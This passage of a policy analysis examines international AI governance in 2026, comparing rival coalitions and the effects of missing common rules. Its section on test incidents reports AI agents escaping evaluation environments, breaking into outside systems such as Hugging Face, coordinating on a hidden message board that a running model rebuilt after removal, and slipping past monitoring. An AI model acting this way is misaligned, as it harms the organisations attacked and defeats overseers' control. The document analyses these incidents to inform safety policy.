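A month before the Shanghai signing, the heads of leading AI companies asked for a much more selective group. They met G7 leaders at a closed lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), which draws on a CNBC source, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the members to exclude China and to cooperate on access to frontier models, trade in chips, and countering cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

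Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "an international forum" that would set "globally accepted standards for testing". Such standards would be hard to achieve without China, so people who are reported to support the same proposal may disagree about which states should belong.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could take a leading role. But American export controls had just made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its most capable models. A coalition that guaranteed access would appeal to governments worried about losing it again, though they would have to trust the United States, whose controls had caused the cutoff.

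The closest existing group is Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. In June, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). He said governments should not see AI mainly as something to restrict.

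Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina were among the new signatories that month, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that 35 states endorsed a joint statement on AI.

The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported that the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, promised in November to protect the technology, ports and power supplies that AI depends on. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) adds that the declaration set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions.

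Pax Silica therefore has influence over chips, one of the main strengths of a club, but uses it to secure supplies instead of requiring safety tests. Its members could, for example, make access to chips depend on such tests, but the American government would first have to accept the kind of rule it now opposes.

### Countries in more than one group

Members of the American and Chinese groups can also support efforts outside them. Some signed the Call for Control, in which leaders asked the UN to explore an international AI institution.

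| Country | WAICO | Pax Silica | Call for Control (September list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | No | No |
| United States | No | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya and South Africa | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany and the Netherlands | No | Yes | Yes |
| India, Japan and the United Kingdom | No | Yes | No |

Kazakhstan's digital minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed an American-backed AI partnership in Washington in June, according to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). About three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Bland (2026) reported in *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body’s First Meeting* that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev also offered to host WAICO's first meeting.

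Kazakhstan has practical reasons to work with both China and the United States. It built its national language model with a Chinese company and gave teachers access to AI through OpenAI licences, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026).

Such double membership may not last. Alekeyev cites an August report by Reuters that the State Department had drafted a letter warning 35 partner countries that Pax Silica might be incompatible with rival groups. The department had not sent the letter by early November. Sending it could reduce the already small number of countries able to carry proposals between Washington and Beijing.

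### If one leading country stays outside

Whether broad membership reduces the danger depends on which countries join. In an invented example, developers in five countries could cause a serious AI accident. The yearly chance is 4% in the United States, 3% in China and 1% in each of three smaller countries. An agreement halves the chance in every country that joins, and accidents in different countries are independent.

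| Which of the five join | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| All five | 4.9% |
| All except one smaller country | 5.4% |
| All except China | 6.4% |
| All except the United States | 6.9% |
| Only the United States and China | 6.3% |

An agreement that included every state except the United States would still prevent some accidents. Its members could share warnings and require American companies to pass tests before selling in their markets, as the EU already can. But they could not see what those companies did before releasing a system, and they could hardly threaten to withhold chips from the country that designs most of them. A smaller country that stayed out would be much easier to pressure.

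The outsider might also go faster because the others had slowed down. If that raised the American risk from 4% to 6%, the total risk would be 8.8%, only slightly lower than with no agreement.

A state that stays outside an agreement can also weaken the members' commitment to it. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, but Russia, China and the United States did not. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave because they feared Russia. An AI agreement without a leading power could lose members in the same way if that power began using AI against them.

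### If only the United States and China agree

In the example, an agreement between these two countries alone does about as well as one that includes everyone except China. They could also negotiate it faster, and each would have to watch only one rival.

Developers could move to the three smaller countries. If that doubled the chance of an accident to 2% in each, the total chance would rise from 6.3% to 9.1%. The United States and China could limit this by controlling exports of chips and models, but other governments might then suspect them of using safety to protect their position.

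Agreements between two countries can also break down because of a third. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. China was not a party and built many such missiles. When the United States left the treaty in 2019, it mainly blamed Russian violations, but American officials also complained that China was free to build the missiles the treaty banned.

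The right membership depends on the rule. A limit on the largest training runs needs the few countries where developers could carry them out, and could start with two. Incident reporting needs nearly every country, because any of them can be a victim, as Australia was. An AI agreement could start small and grow as the 1963 test ban did, with the main powers agreeing first and others joining on the same terms. It would probably also have to give later members a say in its future rules, or they might do what poorer countries did with tax.

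### One organization or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international agreements to compare one central body with many. They found that a central body could have more political power and be cheaper for states to take part in. It could also be slow and brittle, and strict rules could keep states from joining. They warned that a badly designed central body might be worse than many separate ones, and expected many bodies to remain for the time being.

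The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, predicted in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a regime complex would govern AI. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single authority above them. Climate policy has one, which includes the UN climate convention, the IPCC, development banks and networks of cities. Carnegie argues that this arrangement suits AI because different problems need different members, and because governments can start without a treaty. In 2026 governments founded or proposed several new bodies and gave none of them authority over the others, which supports the prediction.

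Having many bodies is hardest on small governments. If six AI bodies each held four week-long meetings a year, an official who attended them all would be away for 24 weeks. A large foreign ministry can divide these meetings among several specialists, but a small one may have to skip most of them and so lose much of the influence that open membership was meant to provide.

Governments can also forum-shop by taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to decide in their favour. In the 1980s the United States was dissatisfied with the UN's intellectual property agency, where developing countries had a majority. It moved the subject into trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in return for stronger patents. Those talks produced a strict World Trade Organization agreement, so forum shopping does not always weaken rules, but it favours governments that have something to offer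 in several forums. China could take a standard that failed at the UN to WAICO, and the United States could take one to Pax Silica.

Separate bodies may also work against each other. Under a UN climate scheme, factories that destroyed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, earned credits they could sell. The gas was a by-product of making a refrigerant that the Montreal Protocol was phasing out, and the credits were worth so much that some factories had a reason to make more of the refrigerant. The EU stopped accepting most of these credits in 2013, and countries brought HFC-23 under the Montreal Protocol in 2016.

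AI could produce a similar conflict. WAICO intends to encourage open-source AI, while a safety body might want to restrict the release of the most dangerous models. Kenya could belong to both organizations and be unable to satisfy both.

But a single body can fail completely. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The EU, China and other members set up a substitute among themselves the following year. An AI organization that depended on American or Chinese consent could be blocked in the same way, but other bodies could then take over some of its work.

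Several bodies can also try different rules, so governments can find out which ones work. This suits rules for labeling AI-generated images, where a poor rule does limited harm. It is much riskier for models that could cause a catastrophe, because a poor rule in one region could harm every other region. For those models, a common minimum standard matters more than variety, even if separate bodies apply it.

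### How separate bodies could work together

Separate bodies could avoid the worst conflicts without merging. They could start by adopting common definitions, as the EU and the Council of Europe have done, and a single form for reporting incidents, so that a company would not have to describe the same attack differently to each body.

They could also accept each other's test results. OECD members have done this for chemicals since 1981, provided that the laboratories follow common methods and pass national inspections. Brazil, Malaysia and South Africa also take part, although they are not OECD members, and all three helped found WAICO. A similar system for AI could therefore include countries from both sides, but only after the safety institutes find out why their results differ.

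One body can also give legal weight to another's work. Under World Trade Organization rules, a food safety measure generally counts as lawful if it follows the Codex Alimentarius, a separate international body's standards. An AI treaty could refer to a technical body's tests in the same way, so its members would not have to negotiate the details.

Some conflicts would remain, so agreements should specify which rule applies when two clash. The EU and China would probably never let WAICO or Pax Silica override their laws, but they might accept a narrower rule that no body may require a country to release a model that another has found too dangerous.

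Officials from rival groups would also need to attend each other's meetings. According to SESEC, the WAICO Council can admit non-member states and international organizations as observers, so a European government could take part in technical discussions without joining. Pax Silica's members could offer similar observer status to Kenya or Brazil if the United States agreed.

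## What follows when funding outpaces common rules

New institutions are worth their cost only if the lack of common rules does harm. Critics say that the imbalance between research funding and common rules has four consequences:

- AI becomes more capable faster than developers learn to control it.
- Governments weaken their rules to attract or keep developers.
- Companies and individual governments make the rules instead.
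- Countries without leading developers face risks that they can neither assess nor influence.

Each of these could also have other causes. Critics who blame the imbalance have to show that things would have gone differently if governments had agreed more rules or funded less research.

### AI agents that escaped from tests

Capabilities may advance faster than safeguards because a more capable model brings in customers, while more careful testing mostly protects people outside the company. Without a common rule, a careful company can therefore lose customers to a careless one.

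In 2026 AI agents repeatedly got out of test environments and into other people's systems.

| Who ran the test | What the agents did | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Entered the systems of three organisations | Anthropic searched its old test records in July |
| OpenAI, spring | Took over a German website for programmers | Outside researchers found the agents' messages in August |
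| OpenAI, July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI later said its models were responsible |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, July | Acted against real people and organisations online | The institute noticed unusual data transfers |

Meta has disclosed a similar case, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI struggled to stop its agents even after it discovered what they were doing. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the German think tank cep, Küsters explains that the agents had been sharing methods on a hidden message board. OpenAI removed the board and fixed the weaknesses behind it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The monitoring system had missed the problem, which staff first noticed because of an unrelated outage.

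Commercial pressure may not be the main explanation for incidents during AI testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, whose test environment had internet access although the instructions told the models it had none. Anthropic considers this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The British institute, AISI, has no commercial product or competitors, yet it found that agents took unsanctioned action online in 10 of 122 runs of one test.

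Simple mistakes are therefore a good explanation for some of the incidents. But the same mistakes would have done much less damage with older models, which were worse at hacking. The testers' precautions had not improved as quickly as the models had.

Such failures can also be rare enough to miss. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006. An inspector who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six.

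### What a common rule would have changed

A day after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar of Texas had called for mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. Some of these measures would have helped more than others.

| Common rule | Probable effect on the 2026 incidents |
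|---|---|
| Outside tests before release | Small, because the agents escaped during tests |
| Security standards for test environments | Large, if testers had to confirm that internet access was closed and watch the tests as they ran |
| Prompt reporting of incidents | Earlier warnings, but only about incidents the tester had noticed |
| A limit on the size of training runs | None, unless it was low enough to prevent these models |

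A rule that only required more tests could even have caused more incidents, unless it also made the tests secure.

There is some direct evidence that reporting helps. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found all three of its incidents by the following day, including some from April. An earlier warning about the German website might have prompted the same search before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI could not have given that warning until it understood what had happened there, and it is unclear when it did. A warning is also not always enough to prevent another incident, since AISI's came a week after OpenAI's disclosure.

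The wording of a reporting rule can also make it useless. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face may not have met all these conditions. A California official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

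Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an incident is unexpected or reveals a security failure. This makes sense because officials often need the report to find out how dangerous an incident was. Their rule would produce more reports about minor events, but a short report takes a company little effort.

The EU's AI Act is the closest existing law to an international rule on such incidents. It did not prevent them, but they happened before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties on developers, so they are a poor test of what an enforced rule can do.

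OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the Commission documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 9 October the EU's panel of independent experts held a special meeting on losses of control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Stanciuc reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December, and that formal investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

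The companies could cite the Act's exemption for testing before release in their defence. Küsters argues that the Act's duty to report incidents also covers only models already on sale. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The exemption may also not cover every model involved, since TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) describes only one of OpenAI's two models as unreleased.

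A common rule could avoid this dispute by covering tests explicitly. Küsters draws a comparison with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary flights.

### How much public research money contributes

Public research funding helped start modern AI and, over the long term, has made it more capable. Grants in Canada and the United States supported work on neural networks for decades, including periods when few companies were interested. Universities also trained many of the people who now work for frontier developers.

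Its effect on today's frontier models is much smaller, because private investment far exceeds public research budgets. Finlay and her co-author observe that most AI research now happens inside companies.

The lack of common rules may therefore have contributed to the incidents, but generous public research budgets probably did not. Cutting those budgets would be a poor way to close the gap because universities would lose some of the researchers who study safety.

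### Whether governments weaken rules to keep developers

Developers can build data centres and hire staff in many countries, so a government may fear that strict rules will send investment elsewhere. If every government reasons this way, all of them could end up with weaker rules than they want. Similar competition for companies helped push the average corporate tax rate worldwide down from about 40% in 1980 to less than 25%.

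California is the most useful case in AI because many frontier developers are based there. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI's leaders had opposed it, and eight of the state's members of Congress had written to Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". Newsom signed a weaker law a year later, without the audits or shutdown requirement.

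Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he also objected that the bill covered the largest models and ignored dangerous uses of smaller ones. Wanting to keep those companies in the state probably influenced his decision, though it is hard to say how much. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody can test that claim, and he has an obvious interest in making it.

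The European cases are weaker evidence than they first appear. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems after long-running complaints that regulation was hurting European companies. In 2025 the Commission had also withdrawn a proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. But the Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which was true. The delay also did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers.

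In July 2024 the United Kingdom promised to legislate for the most powerful AI models, but a year later it had introduced no bill. The Guardian reported that ministers were delaying partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. A government that delays for this reason may be more concerned with protecting an alliance than with competing for companies.

Rivalry between countries can have the same effect without any company threatening to leave. Baker and colleagues found that American and Chinese lawmakers both backed away from stricter proposals because neither country wanted to fall behind the other. American lobbyists argued that strict safety rules would give China the lead. In China, some participants in the debate said the greatest threat to security was failing to develop.

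Strict rules can also spread beyond the market that sets them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels Effect in 2012, argued that companies adopt a large market's rules everywhere when making a separate product would cost too much. This should apply fairly well to testing frontier models, since a company normally trains a model once and sells it worldwide, so a safety assessment done for European regulators covers the same model that people use in Brazil.

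A strict law in one market is less likely to change products elsewhere when companies can comply in that market alone. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft offered the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe would not fall under the law. In 2024 Meta withheld new models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. A strict law can therefore lead to a safer model for everyone, a different product for Europeans, or no product for them at all.

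There is no well-documented case of a leading developer moving its headquarters to escape an AI law. The 2026 incidents have created some pressure for stricter rules, and OpenAI now wants California to strengthen its 2025 law.

### Who answers to whom when others fill the gap

Without common rules, frontier developers write their own, and individual governments apply domestic rules to products and customers abroad.

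| Source of the rules | Answers mainly to | Has little or no say |
|---|---|---|
| A company's safety framework | The company's owners and customers | Anyone else its models might harm |
| California's AI law | California's voters and courts | People in other states and countries |
| The EU's AI Act | EU governments, voters and courts | Developers' home governments, and users outside the EU |
| American export controls | The president, Congress and American courts | Foreign customers |

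Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other companies announced a voluntary safety alliance. The American consumer group Public Citizen objected in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* that such initiatives cannot replace government oversight. But even legislators asked companies to act. In September, Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois called for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

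The outside investigation of that attack illustrates the problem with accountability. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its agents' actions. Mission Local reports that the investigators could study only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. Either period leaves out May, when OpenAI first detected irregular activity. The investigators also agreed not to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards or response had been adequate, and their 91-page analysis gave the public much more information about the agents than about the company.

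A law does not always make it easier to hold a company to account. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this, and state officials would not say whether they were investigating. Californians can at least vote for a different government or ask their legislature to change the law, but a user in Kenya can do neither.

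Export controls give outsiders even less influence. American controls reportedly led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) instead reports that the US government considered limiting foreign access but dropped the idea after Anthropic added safeguards. In both accounts, American officials and an American company settled the matter without involving foreign users.

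Some of these arrangements would exist even with common rules. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first safety frameworks partly to manage their own risks, and the United States would probably restrict chip sales to China even if both countries accepted a safety treaty. Defenders of these arrangements can also argue that a California court holds a company to account better than a distant UN body would. That is a fair argument for people in California, but it doesn't apply to people elsewhere whom the same company can harm.

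### Countries that depend on others for information

A country without leading developers can suffer an AI incident and learn of it only months later, as Australia did. Anthropic's models entered three organisations, and the two that the company managed to reach had noticed nothing.

In the German case, the public learned what had happened because outside researchers investigated. They found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on the site, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website*. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) states that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. The company said it had acted in good faith and had disclosed relevant incidents.

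OpenAI sent the Commission a report on the German case. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) explains that the AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", but the Commission would not say when it had received this one. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that whether OpenAI met the requirement depends on that date.

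Public databases are an unreliable substitute for official reports. The OECD's database has two AI-written entries for a single incident that happened in spring 2026. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. A small government that relied on this database could count the incident twice and place both entries before the models existed.

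Access to testing is also uneven. Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that AISI gets models from the leading companies under voluntary agreements. Most countries have no comparable institute. The leaders who signed the Call for Control asked for scientific expertise and trusted evaluation in every region, which suggests that many governments lack them.

The EU has reduced this problem for its members, few of which have a leading developer. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos as a favour, but since August the Commission has been able to demand access to models. The Commission may still lack the staff to use that access well. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that fewer than a third of the AI Office's employees worked on AI safety before its new powers took effect.

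Distance from the developers only partly explains why governments lack information, because officials close to them lack it too. Members of the US Congress demanded records about the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI and got little. Secrecy about unreleased models affects every government, but a country without a large market or its own developers has much less leverage than the United States. Congress can pass a law forcing American companies to disclose information, and California's attorney general has opened an investigation of the attack.

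### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that each consequence occurs is generally better than the evidence that the imbalance causes it.

| Alleged consequence | Evidence that it occurs | Evidence that missing common rules cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities outrun safeguards | Strong | Moderate, since some incidents were simple mistakes |
| Governments weaken rules to keep developers | Moderate | Weak, since they also had other reasons |
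| Companies and individual governments make the rules | Strong | Moderate, since some would have done so anyway |
| Other countries lack information and influence | Strong | Moderate to strong, since a duty to share reports would help directly |

The evidence that public research funding causes any of the four is weak. These grades could change quickly. If the Commission finds that the companies neglected known risks to save time, the case for blaming competition will be stronger. If a government openly traded a safety rule for a new data centre, that would be better evidence of regulatory competition than any case so far.

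### The case for waiting

Some people think governments are right to fund research now and agree common rules later. Their best argument is that early rules may be wrong. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors could confirm that a model meets a technical limit without anyone knowing whether the limit makes it safe. If a treaty had adopted the American state laws' definition of a critical safety incident, governments might have needed years to correct it, whereas California's legislature can amend its own law in one session.

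This is a good reason to keep detailed limits out of a treaty's main text, but a weaker argument against a duty to report incidents. A reporting rule that is too broad wastes some time, and governments can narrow it later. Waiting also does harm, because without reports testers repeat mistakes that others have already made.

Supporters of waiting also expect national experiments to show which rules work, which requires governments to try different rules and share the results. California, New York and Illinois all used the same definition, so they are repeating one experiment instead of comparing three. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what officials can pass on about companies' internal use of AI. The EU's law, however, lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that sign a confidentiality agreement. Such agreements would make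 national experiments much more useful, and are a modest form of common rule.

Research funding can also make AI safer without any treaty. AISI is publicly funded, and its tests revealed how often agents would act against real targets. A better way to contain agents could help every developer that adopts it, but a company in a hurry can ignore good research.

The most serious alternative to controlling developers is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt society can rely on making models safe or stopping their spread. Wiener, who has written some of the strictest AI bills, similarly says anyone can already download countless open models.

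The attack on Hugging Face partly supports them. The company detected the intrusion itself and defended against it with a Chinese open-weight model running on its own computers. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A strict rule against releasing capable models could have left Hugging Face without that tool.

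Other victims never noticed that Anthropic's models had used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, against them. In one case, automatic checks took about an hour to remove a harmful program that a model had published online, and by then 15 real systems had run it. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* warns that advanced AI can create ways to attack software in minutes or hours. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that American power grids and other essential services are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves from its risks.

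How well resilience works also depends on the danger, since a company can restore a database from a copy but a country cannot undo a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences and accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. Their position is compatible with some control of developers, especially for irreversible harms.

Resilience also needs some of the cooperation that its supporters might hope to avoid. A hospital in Nairobi can fix a weakness only after someone tells it that agents have been exploiting the same one elsewhere. The developer often knows first, but no common rule yet requires it to warn the hospital.
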